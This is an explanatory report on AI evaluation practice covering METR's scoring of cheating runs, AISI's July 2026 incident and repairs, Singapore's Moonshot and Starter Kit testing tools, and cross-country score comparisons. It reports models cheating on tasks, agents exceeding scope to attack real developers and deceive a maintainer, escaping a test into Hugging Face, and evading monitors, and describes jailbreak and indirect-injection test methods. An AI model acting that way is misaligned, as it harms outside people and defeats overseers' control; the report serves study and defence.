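The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same. Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten long tasks, solves four properly, fails two and passes the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if testers discard those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. At 40%, its time horizon is shorter than those tasks, and at 67% or 80% it is longer. Few tasks are that long, so a handful of disputed runs can change the overall estimate.

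Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure gives the most useful measure, which is how often the model does the job properly. But it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved a task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting cheating as success treats finding a hidden answer as programming skill, though real jobs rarely have one. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. That judgement may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures.

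### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. Staff were comparing a new simulated company network with an older one, and had run agents built on seven models through a hacking challenge. Within an hour of the alert they had ended the runs and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, gives these numbers:

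| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent had mistaken two real software developers for targets in the exercise. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

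Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online, so the actions were not 19 separate incidents. The five models' clean records are also weak evidence that they reliably stay in scope. If they shared the 44 runs equally, each had about nine. A model that goes out of scope in one run out of five would still stay in scope for all nine about 13% of the time.

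None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most the models could do. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In four incidents at Anthropic, an outside partner had told the model that it had no internet access and then connected it by mistake.

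### What AISI got wrong

AISI named several causes in its own set-up. It had allowed open internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models. It didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Nobody was watching the runs live, either. The out-of-scope behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected the traffic and raised the alert only after the fact. Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI had caught the problem and stopped it quickly. AISI did act quickly in the hour after the alert, but the behaviour had already gone unnoticed for three days. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to the recent incidents by calling for real-time oversight and warning that detection after the fact would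 not be enough.

Some tasks were also misconfigured, and in a number of runs the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Its cheating study had already described a model that tried to get into the institute's test systems during a task that was accidentally impossible. But faulty tasks don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed.

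The agents also had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. Adding one would be easy, but later experiments suggest that AISI can't rely on such an instruction. In October the institute replayed the episode, giving Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model attacked just as often when researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

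Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Each replay starts with the agent already well advanced toward the attack, so 83% is not the rate to expect in a fresh run. AISI adds that models may behave differently if they suspect they are in a simulation.

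### The pause and the repairs

AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months and promised to make three changes before restarting them. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most testing. The NCSC supported the work.

The first change is tighter control over where agents can connect. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. The second is real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. The third is in test design, where evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do, limit the possible damage in advance, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

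The network controls are probably the most dependable of the three, because they work whatever the model is trying to do. Live monitoring is harder to get right. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the Mythos 5 behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the attack look justified. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening.

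AISI described the October work as a first phase, so some of its security work was unfinished and some evaluations had not restarted. It was also auditing old evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. iTnews reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time it disclosed the incident. In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes its own investigation into the model's behaviour but no review by METR.

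On 16 October three US agencies, including CAISI, also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents go beyond their instructions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should let agents reach only a short list of approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and should start or restart tests only when senior leaders find the risk acceptable.

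Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then set conditions for resuming them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that outside testers must use hardened sandboxes with no internet access, monitor runs continuously and determine whether any tasks are impossible. These precautions are sensible, but if Anthropic applies them to AISI, a company will be setting terms for the government body that examines its products. A future condition might protect the company from an awkward finding more than it protects the public.

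### Realistic or contained

AISI's early cyber tests adapted public hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and too unlike real networks to evaluate advanced systems. The institute therefore built its own simulated networks, with varied operating systems and defensive tools. It also allowed open internet access, since a human attacker would have it. Without that access, a model may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands, and the institute could tell ministers that the model is safer than it is.

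Testers can often contain agents and still give them the tools they need, by keeping copies inside the sandbox or allowing connections to a few approved sites. They could also measure how much containment lowers scores. Suppose a weaker model, under close supervision, solves 48 of 100 tasks with open access and 45 with an approved list. That difference could easily be chance, so testers would have little reason to accept the risk that open access poses to people outside the test. If the score with the approved list were 20, they would need to find out which tools were missing before trusting it.

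Containment can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, and this problem is harder to remove. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out who was operating it and identified the institute by name. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. This matters little for testing whether the model can break into a network, but a great deal for testing whether it would attack somebody without permission.

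The safest way to study that second question is to simulate the strangers as well. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. The test put nobody outside the institute at risk, but it can't show how often the model would attack real projects. That uncertainty is worth accepting in such tests, because the alternative is to experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

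### Who should check a public tester?

AISI disclosed its incident within a week, told the people affected and published a technical report. But it investigated itself and decided which actions counted as out of scope. It had also chosen to leave internet access open, so somebody else should examine that choice.

METR is the obvious candidate to review AISI because it knows this kind of testing well and had already investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR argues that independent researchers should lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth, with permission to run the models and analyse training data. Reviewing AISI on those terms would also need Anthropic's cooperation, since AISI doesn't own Mythos 5.

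METR works with AISI and does similar tests, so it has some interest in governments and companies continuing to allow such tests. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. METR is also short of staff, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

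The terms of the review matter more than METR's ties to AISI. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR made no changes to its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. A review of AISI under a similar agreement would have the same weakness. AISI could reasonably ask METR to leave out attack methods, but it should have no say over findings about its own decisions.

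Other bodies could do part of the job. The NCSC has the technical skill, but it helped with the repairs, so it would be judging some of its own advice. Parliament is more independent, and MPs can already get answers from the institute, as its director's letter about Mythos 5.1 showed. They can't read thousands of transcripts, but they could ask for METR's full report and a date for each unfinished repair.

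Any reviewer depends on what the testers recorded. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy AI tests, argues that an evaluator should be able to tell months later whether a faulty configuration affected a particular run. That requires a record of the version, the settings, who approved them and what changed. Similar records at AISI would let a reviewer see when the institute last approved open internet access, which models it had in mind, and how many stronger ones it tested before anyone reconsidered the approval.

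## Testing an application with AI Verify, Moonshot and the Starter Kits

Even when a government has tested a model, a hospital that uses it still has to test its own application. Singapore offers free tools and guidance for this. AI Verify suits traditional AI, Moonshot suits chatbots and other applications of language models, and two Starter Kits explain which tests to choose and how to read the results.

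### AI Verify

Traditional AI here means a model that sorts cases or predicts a number, such as one that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. A company using AI Verify works through a checklist based on 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and a combined principle covering inclusive growth and social and environmental wellbeing. For each principle, the company records what it does and which documents support that. One safety item, for example, recommends regular tests for possible harms. Good procedures alone can satisfy many items, so a completed checklist is better evidence that somebody took responsibility for the model than that the model works.

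The software measures fairness, explainability and robustness. Suppose the hospital phones the patients whom its model expects to miss an appointment. Among patients who miss one, the model identifies 80 out of 100 under 40 but only 60 out of 100 over 70, so the older patients are less likely to get a useful call. AI Verify's fairness test would show this as a gap in true positive rates, one of the ten measures it offers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) warns that no system can do well on every measure of fairness at once. When the same model predicts a missed appointment, it might be right equally often for both groups, and a hospital that wanted a flattering report could choose that measure instead.

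The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as age or distance from the hospital, contributed to a prediction. The robustness test changes the inputs slightly and measures how far accuracy falls.

AI Verify then produces a report for developers, managers and business partners. At the launch in 2022, IMDA stressed that the toolkit could not guarantee a system free of bias or security risks, according to ZDNET's *Singapore touts need for AI transparency in launch of test toolkit*. The toolkit checks a system against its developer's claims and sets no ethical standard of its own. The company also assesses itself, choosing the data and running the tests. A buyer who receives a report should therefore ask what data the company used and why it chose its measure of fairness.

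### Moonshot

AI Verify's technical tests compare a clear prediction with a clear outcome, so they don't suit a chatbot, which produces paragraphs. Moonshot can test chatbots. The user selects an application or a model, enters its access key, and chooses a set of tests, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. A connector, a short piece of code, sends each question to the application and brings back the answer. If the hospital connects Moonshot to the chatbot rather than to the rented model, each question goes through the system prompt, the leaflet search and any filters, as a patient's would.

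In Moonshot, a recipe is a dataset paired with a scoring method, and a cookbook is a group of recipes. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists four cookbooks that go with the Starter Kit.

| Cookbook | Main contents | Prompts | How Moonshot marks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | General knowledge (MMLU) and facts about Singapore | 17,487 and 276 | Against fixed answers |
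| Undesirable content | AILuminate prompts on crime, hate, self-harm and similar topics | 900 | With Llama Guard, a model trained to spot unsafe text |
| Data disclosure | AILuminate prompts on privacy | 100 | With GPT-4o as the judge |
| Adversarial prompts | Attacks from Meta's CyberSecEval | 251 | With GPT-4o as the judge |

These sets save time, but they don't test what the hospital most needs to know. MMLU includes US history and law, so a good score on it is little evidence that the application gets fasting times right. IMDA notes that the privacy prompts don't directly test for data leakage, and that testers can't use CyberSecEval unchanged on a finished application because the benchmark alters the system prompt. The hospital would have to add its own questions to Moonshot as a new recipe. It can also change the scoring, for example to count refusals instead of unsafe answers.

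For red teaming, a tester types prompts into Moonshot and reads the replies, and can send the same prompt to several systems side by side. Attack modules automatically rewrite prompts to get round a refusal.

Developers can also run Moonshot from the command line, so they can include it in an automated software build, the series of checks that runs whenever someone changes the code. If someone rewrites the chatbot's instructions to make it friendlier, the build can rerun 200 test questions and stop the release if the chatbot gives more wrong answers than before. This is probably Moonshot's most useful role for a small team, because people tend to skip tests they have to remember to run. But a judge that marks inconsistently will sometimes block a good release, so the team needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

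### Choosing risks and setting a pass mark

IMDA's Starter Kit of January 2026 covers five risks and recommends starting with what the application will be used for. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, worked through this with guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte. Its main worry was wrong figures, followed by users manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions, and leaks of customers' data.

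For the hospital's chatbot, the five risks might look like this:

| Risk | An invented failure | Main test | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It gives a fasting time that is in no leaflet | Questions with answers agreed by nurses | Correct and complete answers |
| Bias in decisions | It sends women with chest pain to a GP and men to the emergency department | The same message with one detail changed | Changed recommendations |
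| Undesirable content | It encourages a patient to stop eating for a week | Harmful and borderline requests | Unsafe answers, and refusals of safe questions |
| Data leakage | It reveals a neighbour's appointment | Requests for invented patients' records | Answers that reveal something private |
| Adversarial prompts | It obeys an instruction hidden in a referral letter | Known attacks combined with harmful goals | Successful attacks |

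IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a broad one, with more for riskier applications. A company should set its pass mark before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. It may change the mark afterwards only if it documents the reasons.

For some failures, such as encouraging self-harm, the only acceptable number is zero. For others, the company can set a pass mark by comparing the chatbot with its previous version, the underlying model or the staff who used to do the job. Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's government technology agency runs for other agencies, has 1,600 prompts, and its default pass mark is safe answers to 95% of them. A chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers to the full set and still pass, so the agency investigates any failure on the most serious topics.

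### Tests for the five risks

Long answers are hard to mark as simply right or wrong, so IMDA's method splits them into separate claims and calculates two scores. Suppose the nurses' answer to a question about preparing for surgery contains five claims, and the chatbot makes four, of which three are correct. Its precision is 3/4, or 75%, and its completeness is 3/5, or 60%. IMDA suggests that precision may matter more in a question-answering application, since users can ask for what is missing. That advice is risky for this hospital, because a patient who isn't told to stop taking a blood thinner has no reason to ask about it.

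If an answer is wrong, the search may have found the wrong leaflet or the model may have misread the right one. Testers can tell which happened by logging the passages the search retrieved and comparing them with the ones it should have retrieved. The hospital should also test questions that its leaflets don't answer. KnowOrNot, a free tool from the same government technology agency, removes facts from the source material one at a time and records whether the system still tries to answer.

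How testers check for bias depends on their data. With many past cases and reliable outcomes, they can compare groups, much as AI Verify does. Without such data, they can change one detail and see whether the decision changes. The testing firm Asenion did this for Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose software scores job applicants' answers. Asenion created applicants who differed in sex and race but gave the same answers, and compared the results under the American four-fifths rule. If 50% of applicants from one group succeed and only 30% from another, the second group's rate is 60% of the first's. This is below the rule's 80% threshold, so the employer should investigate. The chatbot's reasons need checking too, because its recommendation can stay the same while its explanation comes to rely on a stereotype.

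Public benchmarks are a starting point for testing undesirable content, though many reflect Western countries. A patient in Singapore may describe drugs in local slang, and RabakBench tests safety in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Testers also need harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a wart, because a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The testing firm AIDX used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 hostile prompts to test a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's HealthTech agency. AIDX found that testers had to include realistic patient behaviour as well as artificial prompts.

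Whether a chatbot leaks confidential information can depend on the language of the question. The testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot and found protections that worked in English but failed in Chinese. Letting the chatbot search company documents made its answers more relevant but also meant it could leak more confidential information.

An adversarial prompt combines a technique, such as telling the model to play a character with no rules, with a harmful goal, such as revealing a password. Testers can therefore take goals from their other tests and pair them with a list of techniques. The user types the prompt in a direct attack, while in an indirect attack the attacker hides it in something the application will read. To test for indirect attacks, the hospital might put an instruction in a dummy referral letter and then ask the application an ordinary question about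 the letter.

Standard attacks are useful but not sufficient. The British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages, with 400 prompts from two public benchmarks and then 386 that people had written for it. The tailored prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

### Reading the results

A single percentage can hide important failures. A chatbot that answers 99% of questions correctly may be dangerous if the ones it gets wrong are all about chest pain. IMDA therefore recommends breaking results down by topic, type of data or attack, and reading the failures before deciding whether the application has passed. Sometimes the judge has marked an acceptable answer as a failure.

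Rare failures are harder to test for, and IMDA understates the difficulty. Its kit repeats a claim from the pilot described below that testers need about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of detecting a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure is only about 63%, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. In a more typical test, a chatbot that leaks nothing in 200 answers could still have a true leak rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The hospital should treat a clean result as setting only an upper limit on the risk.

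### A customer-service chatbot tested for leaks

Suppose an electricity company has a customer-service chatbot that can look up accounts. Before testing, the company decides that the chatbot must never reveal bank details and should leak other information about another customer in fewer than 1% of hostile requests. The company adds invented customers to a copy of its database, each with a unique phone number and a late payment. IMDA calls such planted markers canary phrases.

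Testers write 200 requests for those customers' information. Some are blunt, such as a request for a named person's phone number. In others, the tester spreads the request over several messages, writes in another language or uses a pretext, such as claiming to be the person's husband. Testers also write a separate set of ordinary questions, such as a customer asking for her own balance, to check that the chatbot remains useful.

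A text search can find the planted phone numbers but would miss an answer such as "she is a bit behind this month", so the company also uses an LLM judge. The judge flags 12 of the 200 answers, or 6%.

The judge makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose that staff have compared its marks with their own on other answers, and found that it catches 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 2% of clean answers. If r is the true leak rate, the judge's flags should come to

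0.90r + 0.02(1 − r) = 0.06

so

r = (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.04/0.88 ≈ 4.5%

That is about nine leaks in 200 answers. The judge would have flagged eight of them and missed one, and its other four flags would have been false alarms. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

The corrected figure is still uncertain. Sampling error alone gives the 6% a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 9.3%, or roughly 0.8% to 8.3% after correction. The judge's error rates are also estimates. If staff had checked only 100 clean answers and the judge had wrongly flagged two, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. A false-alarm rate of 6% would be enough to explain all 12 flags.

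With only 200 answers, the company can avoid much of this by having people read them all. The correction is more useful after launch, when the judge might mark 20,000 real conversations a month, too many for people to read.

The chatbot has failed if a human reader confirms even one leak of bank details, whatever the exact rate. To find out why, staff can run the same requests with and without the system prompt. If the chatbot leaks equally often both ways, the instruction to protect customers' data has no effect. They should also check which records the search retrieved. The best remedy is probably to let the chatbot retrieve only the logged-in customer's account, because it can't reveal a record it never receives.

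### What the pilot found

Much of the Starter Kit's advice came from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the organisations were in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the US. Twelve of the applications tested served the organisations' own staff, and most had a person checking the output.

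Each deployer chose the risks that mattered to it. Accuracy was the most common concern, followed by compliance with industry rules and content safety. Some pairs began with a long official list of risks and rated each one. Others asked what would hurt the deployer or its customers most, which was quicker but sometimes needed justifying afterwards. Only five of the 17 cases used standard benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as offensive content. Testers more often wrote questions for the particular application or simulated unusual users.

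The foundation drew four lessons:

1. *Test what matters.* A general score can miss the detail that decides whether an output is usable. In a summary of a colonoscopy report, a wrong number of polyps could make the whole summary worthless, however well it covered everything else.
2. *Don't expect test data to be fit for purpose.* Thirteen of the 17 cases had trouble finding or creating suitable data. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical records, needed experts to label them again.
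3. *Look under the hood.* At the same hospital, the testing firm Softserve checked the facts that the model had extracted from reports, and then whether the recommendation followed from those facts under medical guidelines. These extra checks used ordinary code, so they relied less on an LLM judge.
4. *Use LLMs as judges, but with skill and caution.* Testers used a judge in most cases and usually compared its marks with people's. They also needed experts to define a good answer, which took more of the experts' time than many organisations had expected.

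Most testers used only a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of the two teams' time over two to four weeks. IMDA and the foundation didn't ask for the results. This confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. As a result, though, the pilot shows how firms test applications but gives almost no information about how safe those applications were.

### The demand for open tools

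Ten of the 16 testers ran the tests on their proprietary platforms. The others used custom scripts and libraries they already had. The AI Verify Foundation doesn't mention anybody using Moonshot, although one purpose of the pilot was to guide Moonshot's development.

This is weak evidence against open tools in general, because the pilot recruited specialist firms, many of which sell their own testing platforms and have little reason to use a free alternative in front of a potential customer. A hospital testing its own chatbot, or a start-up without a testing budget, might choose differently. Testers also found proprietary platforms difficult to install inside deployers' networks in the time available.

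Open material was still useful for individual parts of testing. Advai used public attack benchmarks to test CheckMate, and one participant, Ragas, maintains free software for measuring how well answers match their sources. Another, PRISM Eval, has since released its attack tool as open source. Testers seem more willing to share questions, metrics and components than the platforms that combine them. Sharing those parts may be a better use of public money than competing with commercial platforms.

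Moonshot's documentation doesn't fully match IMDA's January kit. The draft Starter Kit came with seven baseline tests in May 2025, according to FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*. The foundation's list of cookbooks still follows the draft's four risks, and it has seven tests if the AILuminate harm categories count as one. It describes version 3 of CyberSecEval, with an upgrade to come, but the January kit lists version 4 as already available in Moonshot. The documentation may lag behind the software. Even so, a hospital's IT staff would have to work out which is right, and small doubts like this push people towards a paid product with a support line.

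The lack of a cookbook for bias is easier to defend. IMDA considers biased decisions too dependent on context for a standard public test, so more maintenance wouldn't produce one.

Three of the participants' four requests were for things that software can't provide: more awareness of risks, common standards for what and how to test, and accreditation of testers. The foundation has since introduced accreditation, and Singapore has proposed an international testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on its toolkits. The fourth request was for more automation. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, a testing firm, also complained that testing is costly and complex for organisations without large budgets. This is the clearest demand in the pilot for a tool like Moonshot.

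### The sandbox and the testing of agents

On 7 July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It expanded testing to cover AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection, the direct and indirect attacks described above (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). Adding agents filled a gap, since only three of the pilot's 17 applications had used a model to direct an agent's work.

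The programme's clearest public product so far is a second Starter Kit, for testing agents, which IMDA launched on 14 October 2026. It draws on tests in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, work by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and consultation with more than 20 deployers and testers. Its four steps, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, are to identify risks such as mistaken or unauthorised actions, design realistic tests, analyse the logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

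Its main difference from the first kit is that testers examine an agent's whole trajectory, meaning everything it does between receiving a task and finishing it. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, mentioned an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted that as a success.

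Suppose the electricity company now lets its chatbot issue refunds, and the agent pays a customer exactly the £40 they are owed. Testers can see from the log that it read 300 other customers' accounts to find a similar case, then approved the payment through a tool meant for managers. Testers following the kit would fail the agent even though the refund was correct, because they would also check which tools it used, what information it read, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

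Checking an agent's steps takes more work than marking its answers, because an agent can reach the same result by several acceptable routes. For example, the company shouldn't fail an agent for checking the tariff before the meter reading instead of after. Rules about what the agent must never do, such as opening an account unrelated to the request, are easier to check automatically than an ideal sequence of steps.

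The trajectory includes the agent's written reasoning, but AISI's study of cheating showed that its actions are better evidence. The payment system's record of who approved the £40 doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, so the company should keep that record where the agent can't change it.

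## Comparing results between countries

Test scores from different governments are harder to compare than a company's monthly scores for its own chatbot, which come from the same staff running the same test. If Singapore reports that a model got 90% of a test right and Britain reports 95%, readers can't tell whether the gap is due to chance or to small differences in how the two institutes ran the test. The International Network, whose members are the institutes of nine countries and the EU, has published three joint exercises in which members tested the same models and compared their findings.

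| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tests | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | Moonshot and Inspect |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking tasks | Moonshot for languages, Inspect for cyber |
| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cyber) | Unnamed | Agents' behaviour in nine languages, hacking tasks | Moonshot for leaks and fraud, Inspect for cyber |

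### Three scores for one model

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes in the pilot showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams shared their code, read the logs together and traced the difference to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long an answer the model could write. After they fixed both, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK.

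Suppose a problem asks how many masks a ward has left after using 15 from three boxes of 24. The model works through it and ends with "57 masks are left of the original 72". Software that takes the last number in the text will record 72 and mark the correct answer wrong. If the length limit cuts the model off halfway, the software may find only the 72 from the first step.

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and some of its questions have no answer in the passage. There was no fault to fix here, but the scores were further apart: 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples. Singapore gave it similar instructions and four examples. The US asked it to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this benchmark.

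The scoring rule makes such details matter. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that belong in the answer) and recall (the share of the answer's words that the model gave). Say the right answer is "six hours before surgery" and the model writes "You should stop eating six hours before surgery". Its recall is 100% but its precision is only 50%, because four of its eight words are extra, so its F1 is

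2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

An instruction to reply with the shortest exact phrase would raise that score to 1, although the model's knowledge would be unchanged. Part of the American lead may have come from this kind of instruction. The British figure is closer to what a user gets from a plain request, and the American figure is closer to what the model can do, so a report that gives either figure without the prompt will mislead some readers.

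### Settings that change a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since published a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which lists the settings they should record. One is temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary, because a provider processes many customers' requests together and the grouping can affect the calculations. Another is the provider, because two companies may sell access to the same open model but one may run a compressed version or accept shorter inputs. The guide therefore advises testers, as Abbas and colleagues do, to check early results against published scores.

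In July 2025 British, Australian and EU staff measured how much several settings affect test results. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that they ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the agent's instructions made no significant difference. Removing one of its tools also made no significant difference, probably because the remaining tools could do much the same work.

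Temperature had a significant effect only on Model E, which solved fewer tasks at higher temperatures. Model F's results barely changed, probably because it was also set to choose each token from the 64 most probable ones, which ruled out very unlikely tokens. Model E had no such limit. Two institutes could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 but run different tests if only one of them set such a limit.

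The token budget results are probably out of date. On the harder set of tasks, Model E had used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures, but doubling the limit barely helped, and both models' gains had mostly levelled off before 1 million. In 2026, AISI warned that small budgets understate the cyber risk of newer models, which can make better use of a long attempt.

Institutes also have to agree how to count repeated attempts. On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Suppose it solves a task 30% of the time. An institute that averages ten attempts will record about 30%. One that checks whether the model ever succeeds in ten attempts will record a success about 97% of the time. The average suits a business that needs reliable work, and the second method suits a test of what a patient attacker could achieve.

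### Ten languages and one judge

In the pilot, the model did better in English than in any of the other 13 languages, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The American team had put English examples of step-by-step reasoning before every question, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages.

For the February 2025 exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them all on two models. An LLM judge marked the answers, and speakers of each language at the members' institutes marked them again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 74% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English.

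The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The judge often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about testing its DNA. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test required. The judge accepted the answer, but the human annotator rejected it.

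A judge can agree with human annotators on most answers and still miss many of the unacceptable ones. Japanese annotators marked 400 of one model's answers and found 81 unacceptable. The judge rejected 41 of those and accepted the other 40. It rejected none of the answers that the annotators had accepted, so the two agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 90% of cases. But an institute that relied on the judge would have reported that 10% of the answers were unacceptable, while one that relied on the annotators would have reported 20%. For the other model, the judge rejected only 11 of the 30 answers that the annotators found unacceptable.

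The judge could also be inconsistent between languages. It accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition. It flagged the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, as endorsing illegal weapons.

Human judgments can also be inconsistent. English and French annotators disagreed about two nearly identical answers on disabling copyright protection because only the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to use. A Korean reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. Laws differ too. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poems, but Canada's annotator pointed out that the copyright had expired there at the start of 2016, so helping was lawful. A score for "harmful answers" can therefore vary between countries even if the model, prompt and answer are the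 same.

The British institute led the cyber half of the exercise. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each task in Cybench and in a benchmark that France had developed. Members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all read the results in Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), these steps saved much of the time that the pilot's teams had spent working out why their results differed.

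### Agents in nine languages

In the July 2025 exercise, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but had a hostile instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent would read. A third group left out something important, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document. Two LLM judges and human annotators graded everything the agent did, as well as its final answer.

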